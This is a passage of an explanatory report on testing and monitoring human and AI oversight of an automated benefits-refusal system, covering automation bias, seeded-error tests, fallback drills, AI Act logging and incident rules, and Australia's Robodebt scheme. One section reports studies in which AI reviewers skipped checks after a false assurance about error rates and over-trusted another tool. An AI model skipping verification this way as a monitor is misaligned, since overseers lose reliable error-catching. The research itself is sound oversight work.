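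Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some work searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This comparison is less certain than the fall in admissions because legal and practical obstacles prevented the trial from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The trial measured the effect of giving teams advice, not the share of the algorithm's errors that they caught.

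### Overriding unevenly across groups

An override can introduce discrimination into a fair system or reduce it in an unfair one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when participants used the fair AI, and participants who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. People often rejected the AI's advice, but it still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

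The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because participants overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. These preferences influenced decisions about as much with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own views of fairness. Telling caseworkers to "be fair" may therefore achieve little if their managers reward something else.

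Discrimination can also arise when officials differ in how often they follow the same advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges varied in how often they followed the recommendations. The benefits agency could have the same problem if one office accepted 95% of proposed approvals, another accepted 80%, and more claimants of foreign origin lived near the second office. Even if each office treated its own claimants alike, the agency would approve a smaller share of claimants of foreign origin than of other claimants with the same eligibility score.

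Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that combining recruiters' experience with AI could help reduce bias in hiring, but that few studies have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

The child-protection studies are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers were more willing to override the tool for families in richer neighbourhoods. In the Colorado trial, the score roughly halved differences in harm between groups of children by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the findings for them are particularly uncertain.

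### Which conditions make a difference?

A caseworker may catch an error in one setting and miss it in another. The evidence is much stronger for conditions that affect automation bias than for those that affect uneven overriding.

**Effort and workload.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that also links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks. If an agency gives caseworkers more refusals to check, they are therefore likely to fall behind and catch a smaller share of the errors.

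Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. One reason may be that explanations can have opposite effects. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking an answer easier than doing the whole task. For example, "wage of €1,900, payroll record dated 3 March" gives a caseworker a date to compare with the date of the job loss. "Income: strong negative influence" makes the refusal look well reasoned without helping anyone check it.

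People rely less on a system if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. But they like this arrangement less than an easier one (*Usable Is Not Enough*, 2026). It also takes more time, so the agency might require it only for refusals of households without other income.

**Error rate.** In visual searches, people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. If caseworkers have the same tendency, a more accurate system will be harder to oversee. In the benefits system, 95 of every 100 proposed refusals are correct, and a caseworker who has just confirmed 40 in a row may not look closely at the next. First interactions with a system also strongly influence later behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an agency that starts with easy claims could teach its staff to trust the system too much.

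The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they could not judge their decisions because they never learned the outcomes. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

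Feedback that covers only the system's errors could do harm. People who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake rely on it less, even when it is more accurate than they are. The bail judges' overreaction to one violent offence suggests that dramatic cases are especially misleading. A monthly report to caseworkers should therefore include correct decisions they overturned as well as wrong refusals they missed.

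Having to answer to others for a decision can reduce automation bias, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. But a recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright found that recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases where judges could have gone either way, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. This is another reason to review confirmed refusals as well as overrides.

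Bias tests and larger teams may help reduce uneven overriding. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs increased the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by up to 13%. In the Colorado trial, the algorithm improved equity more when larger teams used it. Neither result shows that the same measure would work for benefit claims, but the agency could try having several caseworkers discuss the hardest refusals.

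### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that requiring such oversight can do harm (Green, 2021). He identified two flaws: people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

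Suppose the benefits agency knows that its system proposes 100 wrong refusals a month. Without human reviewers, it would have to defend that number or improve the system. If it has reviewers, it can instead tell parliament that a person checks every refusal, even if that person has one minute per case. If a family loses its home after a wrong refusal, an inquiry will trace the refusal to the caseworker who confirmed it.

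Researchers call a person who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that clinicians and patients could take the blame in this way when medical AI fails.

A recent welfare example supports Green's concern about false reassurance. According to a public register of government algorithms, caseworkers who use Avola, a decision-support tool, have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that seems objective. The paper examines what could go wrong with Avola but does not measure how often caseworkers miss its errors.

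Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage process of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

Later studies support only part of Green's argument. The hiring experiments suggest that people often fail as overseers, but the child-protection studies show that some can do the job well. But the argument about false reassurance does not depend on every overseer failing, because a rule that merely requires a reviewer reassures the public just as much however many errors the reviewer catches.

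### The case for tested oversight

Many defenders of human oversight agree that a reviewer's presence is not enough, and want organisations to design and test the reviewer's role. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* made this case while the Act was still a proposal. It gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving car in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. A realistic test could have shown that nobody can take over in that time.

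Defenders also specify what overseers need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overrides do not harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they complete. Gaube and colleagues begin by defining the task and its risks. In their hiring example, an AI scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and the main risk is that a score understates an applicant's suitability. Knowing this helps an overseer more than a general instruction to check the scores, because they can look for underrated applicants.

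Some reasons for involving people have little to do with average accuracy. A legal article also called *Better Together?* links human oversight to fairness, which it understands as accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A claimant may reasonably want to explain an unusual situation to someone who can respond, even if that person makes as many errors as the system. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. These are good reasons to give people a hearing, but they do not show that a caseworker who never speaks to the claimant will catch errors.

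Meeting the conditions for good oversight can also take a lot of staff time. If teams of five spent five minutes on each of the agency's 2,000 monthly refusals, roughly imitating the Colorado meetings, they would need 833 hours a month, the work of more than six full-time caseworkers. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green was still pointing out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

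Green and the defenders of tested oversight both want evidence, but they disagree mainly about what an agency may do before it has any. Green would not let it adopt the algorithm, while others would accept careful design and later correction. In the benefits example, each month of delay adds 200 errors if caseworkers alone get 5% of claims wrong, but prevents 200 if they get only 1% wrong. An agency should therefore measure its existing process before deciding whether to wait.

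### Can a second AI model share the reviewing?

A second AI model could check every claim at little cost and would not get tired. It would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. There is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. This finding supports combining people with AI, but it does not establish that one AI model can catch another's errors.

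Two models may fail together if they were trained on similar data or read the same faulty record, as in the common-cause failures described earlier. Suppose late payroll records caused 24 of the agency's 100 wrong refusals. An AI reviewer that uses the same records might miss all 24 and catch 60% of the other 76, leaving about 54 undetected.

An AI reviewer can also trust the first system too much. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software show automation bias by relying too heavily on another tool's assurances. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers, apparently also AI models, checked briefs drafted by AI. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told that 3% of drafts contained errors, but looked something up in every review when told the true figure, 30%.

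When reviewers received the false assurance, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the real error rate. Every reviewer who looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the failures came from not checking rather than from an inability to recognise the error. *Counting the Bandages* also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information worked better than warning the model about it. The agency could apply this by hiding the first system's confidence score from the AI reviewer.

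Caseworkers too might check a claim less carefully if they know a second AI has already checked it. If they catch 60% of the original 100 wrong refusals by themselves, 40 remain. If the AI reviewer first reduces the total to 54, but caseworkers then catch only 30% of those, about 38 remain. The second model would have found 46 errors but reduced the final number of wrong refusals by only about two.

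Letting the AI reviewer only hold a refusal or add a reason for concern would be safer than also letting it clear refusals for release or tell caseworkers that it found no problem. Caseworkers would still have to check the remaining refusals, so this would save little staff time. The AI reviewer also would not replace the overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act, who must be a natural person.

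## How are fallbacks and overrides tested and monitored?

Before launch, the benefits agency and its provider have to test how many wrong refusals the agency's own caseworkers catch and whether its hold on refusals works when a data transfer goes wrong, because published experiments cannot show either. They also have to keep measuring both after launch, because staff leave, data sources change and the provider updates the software.

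### Verification and validation

The draft CEN-CENELEC standard prEN 18228 defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, an alternative calculation or a document review. Validation, in its usual engineering sense, checks that a control serves its purpose in actual use, which for a fallback means reducing harm. ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives verification and validation separate processes and outputs.

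A control can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the system to hold all refusals once there are more than 130 in a day. If a test shows that the hold starts at the 131st refusal and no further letters go out, the agency has verified the control. But the control fails validation if nobody then decides the held claims, because eligible households still have no income. ISO/IEC also count control as effective only if its side effects are acceptable, so a hold that stopped existing payments too would not qualify.

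The agency could validate the rule that refers refusals of households without other income by introducing it in half its offices first. In the earlier example, the rule cuts the number of households that miss the rent from 20 a month to five. If both halves handle the same number of claims, about 30 households would miss the rent over three months in the offices without the rule, and about eight in the offices with it. The agency would have to ask claimants or charities about missed rent, because its own records don't show it. It should also have a good reason for delaying the protection in some offices, such as being unable to train all its staff at once.

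CEN-CENELEC's draft has a separate clause on testing, which covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting the tests. A test plan sets out the objectives, means and schedule in writing, and belongs in the provider's risk management file. Real-world testing is temporary and takes place outside a laboratory or simulation. It can include a usability study, for example to see whether caseworkers find the override button, and participants may have to give informed consent.

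The plan should also state what counts as a pass. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and that an organisation can justify any design in hindsight as the best possible one.

Human oversight can be tested with a checklist or an empirical test. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Empirical tests do, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not apply in other settings.

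Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test if a checklist gives unclear results. However, a clear result can also be misleading. An agency with a stop button and trained caseworkers would tick both boxes even if the caseworkers had only one minute per case. It should therefore test its reviewers wherever a missed error could do serious harm, even if the checklist reveals no problem.

### A fallback drill, step by step

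A drill is a rehearsal of the fallback. The agency could rehearse the faulty overnight transfer that attaches other people's wages to claims:

1. A manager writes the test plan, including the pass criteria and who can stop the drill.
2. The provider loads a copy of the system with 500 closed claims whose correct outcomes the agency knows. Technicians attach the wrong wages to some of them.
3. The copy decides the claims at normal speed. Staff record when the hold starts and how many wrong refusals come before it.
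4. An alert goes to the supervisor on duty, who does not know the date of the drill. In a second run the organisers block the alert, and the hold should start anyway.
5. Staff check that refusals stay on hold while approvals and existing payments continue. They then disconnect the model to check that no letters go out without a release signal.
6. Caseworkers decide 30 urgent claims by hand, using employers' letters and bank statements instead of the payroll record. At 20 minutes each, this should take 10 hours. If it takes 15, the agency needs half as many caseworkers again.
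7. Staff send the notices to test addresses and ask a few people outside the project what they would do after reading them.
8. Technicians restore the correct data. A named manager checks the criteria for restarting and releases the held claims in batches, with automated refusals last.
9. Staff account for all 500 claims, each of which should have exactly one decision.

The last step guards against faulty handovers when claims return to the system. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed either to happen or not to happen. If the transfer of a claim is atomic, either the caseworker or the system has the claim, never both or neither.

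Testing a copy of the system cannot show whether the real print room stops sending letters. The agency could check this with a short live drill on a quiet day, since delaying refusal letters by an hour does little harm.

One successful drill is weak evidence, because a hold that fails one time in three would pass a single drill two times in three. Technicians can repeat the automatic steps every night, but the steps that involve caseworkers take up staff time, so the agency will have fewer results for them. The agency should repeat the drill at least after any change to the software, the data feeds or the team. Knight Capital never retested its old trading function after moving the counter that stopped it. NIST also suggests red-teaming at set intervals, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

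### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, an agency inserts known wrong outputs into caseworkers' normal work and counts how many they catch. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the probability that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A team that misses 5% of errors has just under a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485), and a team that misses more has a smaller chance. If the team catches all 59, the agency can be 95% confident that the team misses fewer than 5%. With 58 errors the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence. The same calculation applies to an automatic hold that works in 59 independent test runs.

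A test with no room for mistakes often fails good reviewers. The agency can allow some misses if it seeds more errors:

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance that a team with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

Few human reviewers are likely to catch more than 95% of errors. For a team like the one in earlier examples, which catches about 60%, an estimate of the catch rate is more useful than a pass or fail. If the team catches 60 of 100 seeded errors, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. That is enough to show that the review reduces errors overall, because if 100 of 2,000 refusals are wrong and reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the 1,900 correct ones, they need to catch only 19 of the 100 errors to break even.

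The test also has to include correct refusals, because a caseworker who overturned every refusal would catch every seeded error. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than 1% of correct refusals, the agency would need them to check 299 correct refusals without overturning any.

#### What the test distorts

Seeding makes errors more common. If the agency adds 59 wrong refusals to a month's 2,000, the share of wrong ones rises from 5% to 7.7%. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, so the test may make reviewers look better than they are. Spreading the 59 errors over six months would raise the share to only about 5.5%.

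The agency can also only seed errors that it knows about. If it takes them from successful appeals, they will resemble errors that somebody has already noticed, so the catch rate will overstate how often caseworkers catch other errors. The seeded errors also need to vary, because caseworkers who catch 59 errors in which the wages belong to someone with the same name may still miss a late payroll record.

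Caseworkers may also be more careful if they know a test is under way. But secret tests could damage their trust in management, particularly if managers use the results to punish people. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tests happen throughout the year but not which claims are included.

A team's result can hide one very poor reviewer, but testing four caseworkers separately to the same standard would take 236 seeded errors, or 59 hours of review at 15 minutes each. The agency must also make sure a seeded refusal never reaches a real person. It can use closed claims with changed names and block the letters, as long as caseworkers cannot see that the letters are blocked.

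#### Testing for automation bias

DIN's published contents list for the draft oversight standard includes testing for automation bias but no method for it. A test that plants errors for caseworkers to catch is not enough on its own to show automation bias, since a caseworker may also miss an error because the claim is difficult.

The agency could instead prepare two versions of each claim, one with the system's wrong proposal and one with no proposal, and randomly assign each caseworker one version of each claim. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 20% of the claims without a proposal and 40% of those with one, the proposal accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Better training on benefit law might reduce the errors caseworkers make without a proposal, while hiding the proposal until the caseworker has recorded a view might reduce the extra errors.

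NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) could help an agency combine such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, which was open for comment until 6 October 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The agency might use the drill and the seeded-error test as two Events and collect data on how well it protects households from wrong refusals. NIST wants the method to be customisable, so two agencies could follow it and still choose different measures.

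### What should the agency measure in operation?

After launch, the agency needs measures that reveal a failing control early, and thresholds that trigger a specific response. Some possible thresholds are:

| Measure | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene: days from the system's output until a correction takes effect | More than 5% of urgent cases take over five days | Pay urgent claimants provisionally |
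| Queue length: waiting claims divided by the number caseworkers can decide in a day | Three days' work, or 234 claims for four caseworkers | Hold other refusals while caseworkers decide urgent claims |
| Override rate by group: share of proposed refusals that caseworkers replace | One group's rate is twice another's for three months | Have a second caseworker check the disadvantaged group's refusals before they go out |
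| Seeded errors caught | Fewer than 20 of 50 | Have other caseworkers decide refusals of households without other income from the beginning |
| Reversals on appeal | More than 30 in a month, if 20 is normal | Hold refusals that have the same cause |

The threshold for time to intervene depends on the slowest cases because an average would hide them. The measures also need to be read together. If managers push caseworkers to shorten the queue, the caseworkers may confirm refusals without checking them. The queue then gets shorter, but the caseworkers catch a smaller share of the seeded errors.

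Thresholds should allow for chance. If 20 appeals normally succeed each month, the number would exceed 30 by chance about once in six years. A team that catches 60% of errors would catch fewer than 20 of 50 seeded errors in only about one test in 700, while a team that catches 25% would almost always fall below that threshold.

Differences between groups take longer to interpret. Suppose that in one month caseworkers replace 30 of 1,000 proposed refusals for claimants with local surnames and 15 of 1,000 for those with foreign ones. If caseworkers treated both groups alike, a gap this large would still occur by chance in roughly one month in 30, so the threshold requires three months. Even a lasting gap might not mean that caseworkers treat the groups differently, because the system may make fewer errors for one group. The agency can check by re-deciding a sample of claims from both groups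 using independent data.

Reversals on appeal are valuable because they come from outside the team, but they arrive late. If an appeal takes six weeks, a fault that starts in March may not affect the figures until late April.

#### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that caseworkers are not checking it. In both of these examples, the system proposes 2,000 refusals and caseworkers replace 20 of them:

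| | Accurate system, attentive caseworkers | Less accurate system, inattentive caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals proposed | 20 | 100 |
| Share of them caught | 90% | 18% |
| Wrong refusals replaced | 18 | 18 |
| Correct refusals replaced by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals sent | 2 | 82 |

A manager who saw only the 1% could not tell attentive caseworkers from inattentive ones. Seeding 50 errors would show the difference, because attentive caseworkers would catch about 45 and inattentive ones about nine. The agency could also have someone independently decide 100 of the confirmed refusals again. If the caseworkers were inattentive, about four of the 100 would be wrong, and the chance of finding no errors would be 1.5%.

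For the same reason, managers should not set a target for overrides. Caseworkers required to override 5% of refusals could meet the target by overturning correct ones.

### What the system has to log

The agency can calculate these measures only if someone has recorded the necessary data. The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, from CEN-CENELEC, requires providers to design AI systems that record events automatically throughout their life cycle. The logs should help people to:

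- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- monitor the system after it is on the market;
- monitor its operation as deployers.

Systems for remote biometric identification have additional requirements, including a clause on the people involved in the review.

Events to log can include changes in inputs, performance, security and data quality. In the benefits system, these might be a payroll feed that stops sending records, a fall in accuracy, a login from an unknown device, and a rise in records without a date. The provider must choose a level of detail that suits the system's purpose and the hazardous situations it has identified. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, so if a drill reveals a missing record, the provider should change what the system logs.

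In the draft, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it was operating within its intended purpose and was still the version originally supplied. This helps explain what the system did, but not necessarily what the caseworker did. To measure time to intervene, the agency needs to record when the system produced its output in each case, when a caseworker opened the case, when the caseworker decided, and when the decision took effect. If a refusal letter goes out at three o'clock and a caseworker replaces the refusal at four, a log with only the time of the caseworker's decision would make the override look successful.

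An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, also covers AI logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes it as the technical layer, while the European standard connects that work to the AI Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

### Monitoring and serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Deployers may supply some of these data, which let the provider check its assumption about what share of the system's errors caseworkers catch. If the agency's tests show a lower share, the provider may need to add another control. The contract should therefore specify which test results the agency will share.

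Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The definition of a serious incident, which the CEN-CENELEC risk management draft reproduces, includes a death, serious harm to health, and a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The system can cause these "directly or indirectly", so an incident may still count if a caseworker confirmed the wrong output. Whether a single wrong refusal breaches such an obligation is a legal question, but 87 wrong refusals from one faulty transfer would be a stronger case for a breach.

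The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates depend on the type of incident:

| Incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

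The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the agency waited ten days before telling the provider about the wrong refusals, the provider might have only five left. It can submit an incomplete report first and add the details later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Holding refusals would normally comply with this rule, but overwriting the faulty version without keeping a copy could destroy the evidence.

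NIST's guidance also covers less serious problems. Under Manage 4.1, a monitoring plan includes appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery and change management. Under Manage 4.3, organisations tell affected communities about incidents and errors, and NIST suggests keeping a database of errors and near misses. A wrong refusal that a caseworker stops is a near miss. If caseworkers stop 60 a month, the agency can use those cases to look for a faulty data source without waiting for a family to lose its income.

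NIST also suggests keeping a database of changes to the system that records the reason for each change and how the organisation tested it. If the override rate halves in the week after an update, the agency can look up what changed and use a seeded-error test to find out whether the system has improved or caseworkers have stopped noticing its errors.

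## What would the controls look like in a benefits system?

The benefits agency can put its controls into one table, with a person exposed, an owner and a test for every risk. This design covers five risks. It takes the people exposed from the stakeholder map, and each fallback has to pass the timing test for the household that can wait least. The first half of the table covers what the provider and the agency do before launch:

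| Risk | Person exposed | Requirement | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | A parent without savings whose job has just ended | AI Act, Article 9(5): reduce risks through design first | The system compares the date of each wage with the date of the job loss |
| Data-matching error | A claimant who shares a name with someone in work | Article 15(4): take measures against errors and faults | A wage counts only if name, birth date and address all agree |
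| Outage | Anyone waiting for a first payment | Article 27: state what happens if a risk materialises | Existing payments run separately, and no letter goes out without a release signal |
| Uneven errors across groups | Self-employed claimants, who were rare in the training data | Article 10: examine training data for bias | The provider adds such claims to the training data and tests accuracy for each group |
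| Reviewer overload | Households in the queue, and caseworkers who take the blame for missed errors | Article 26(2): give overseers training, authority and support | The system proposes no more refusals a day than caseworkers can check |

The second half covers what happens once the system is in use:

| Risk | Trigger | Fallback | Override | Owner | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
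| Wrongful refusal | The system proposes to refuse a household without other income, or the wage record predates the job loss | A caseworker decides the claim | The caseworker replaces the refusal without a manager's signature | Head of claims | Caseworkers catch at least 20 of 50 seeded errors, and fewer households miss the rent |
| Data-matching error | Personal details disagree, or refusals pass 130 in a day | Refer the claim, or hold all refusals | The caseworker detaches the wrong wage, and the overnight recalculation cannot restore it | Data manager | The system stops all 59 test claims that carry someone else's wage |
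| Outage | The payroll feed or the system sends no signal for an hour | Caseworkers decide urgent claims, and the agency pays provisionally those they cannot reach | The supervisor on duty can start the hold early | Head of operations | A drill accounts for all 500 test claims |
| Uneven errors across groups | Caseworkers replace one group's refusals at twice another's rate for three months | A second caseworker checks the disadvantaged group's refusals | Either caseworker can replace the refusal | Equality officer | Independent checks of past claims find similar error rates in both groups |
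| Reviewer overload | The queue passes three days' work | Hold other refusals while caseworkers decide urgent claims | A supervisor can pause automated refusals | Director | Caseworkers catch as many seeded errors in the busiest week as in a quiet one |

Each owner is one named person with a deputy, and needs control over the resources the fallback uses. For example, the head of claims could not own the risk of reviewer overload if only the director can move staff between offices. The provider makes most of the design changes, but all five owners work for the agency, because a software company cannot decide a claim or authorise a payment.

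The controls also draw on the same caseworkers' time. Suppose the check on uneven errors requires a second review of 500 refusals a month, which takes 125 hours at 15 minutes each. The four caseworkers in the staffing example have only about 20 hours a month to spare. They would fall behind by about 315 claims a month, and the queue would pass its limit of 234 in about three weeks. The agency therefore has to decide in advance which control takes priority. The obvious choice is to put households without other income first, even if this delays the second review for everyone else.

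NIST suggests that organisations also document residual risks and note which they have accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced. For wrongful refusal, the agency might write "five households a month miss the rent, accepted by the director on 1 March".

This design assumes that the agency applies benefit law correctly and acts on evidence of its own mistakes. In Australia and the Netherlands, public authorities pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money over several years while officials and ministers ignored such evidence.

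### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software applied a fixed arithmetical rule that people had written and did not use machine learning, so neither biased training data nor an unpredictable model can explain what went wrong.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

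The software compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual wages their employers reported to the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the software assigned A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person then appeared not to have reported A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

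Australian law bases these benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, so average income alone could not prove a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid unless the government had other evidence that the person's income was likely to have been constant.

#### What review existed?

Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and had staff investigate the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average a person's income only after trying every other possible way to find the real figures.

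Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers for payslips, and people had to find their own from up to five years earlier. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, which would have taken its officers 39 years at the old rate.

A person could still ask for a reassessment, but it often came late. Glenn describes a woman with several casual jobs who was told she owed A$4,386.09. A debt collector demanded immediate payment, and she agreed to pay in instalments. A manual reassessment then cut the debt to A$507.55. By that time she had told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

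Staff who saw errors could not always correct them. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's account that officers could not check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already provided.

#### Who raised warnings?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that people inside and outside the government had raised concerns from the beginning:

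| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | A briefing told ministers that the scheme needed new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and said no legislation was required |
| 2015 | Only 40% of people in a pilot contacted the department after its first letter | The department expanded the scheme |
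| 2016 | Staff reported errors | Briefings to the minister left out their concerns |
| Early 2017 | A whistleblower, welfare groups and journalists criticised the debts | The department paused the scheme, improved the letters and screens, and later resumed it |
| 2015–2019 | A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department continued to use it |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

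Academics noticed the problem too. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the data for the Royal Commission, recalls that he warned about averaging in 2017.

The pilot should have been enough to stop the scheme. The Commission concluded that, if the pilot's results were repeated at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. That would be about 470,000 of the 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17. But the department measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. The appeal rate in the pilot was also below normal, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because people may not have understood the letter.

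#### Why did nothing stop it?

Outside review failed partly because officials misled the reviewers. In April 2017, Glenn found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, and recommended better letters, more help for vulnerable people and a slower rollout. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services as they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

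Ministers could also have asked more questions. The Royal Commission, quoted by Beach, found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison knew the scheme used averaging and had read that it needed legislation, but did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise. The anti-corruption investigation cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

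Much of this evidence took years to come out. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It includes payments to people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.

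### Would the agency's controls have stopped Robodebt?

Some of these controls would probably have prevented many of the wrong debts. Averaging was itself a fallback, which the software used when it lacked fortnightly figures. A safer fallback would have been to raise no debt until an officer had obtained the employer's records. This would have limited reviews to the number staff could handle, but it would also have removed most of the expected savings, so the department had a strong reason to reject it.

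The department could also have validated the averaging method by taking 300 debts from the pilot and having officers establish the real fortnightly income for each. If 60% of the debts had been wrong, checking even 20 would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Some people did owe money, but the check would have shown that averaging could not tell them apart from those who did not.

The control for uneven errors could have identified the people harmed most. Averaging income is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it is most misleading for people with casual or seasonal work. The check on data matching would have caught another fault the whistleblower reported, in which the software counted the same income twice because it misidentified the employer.

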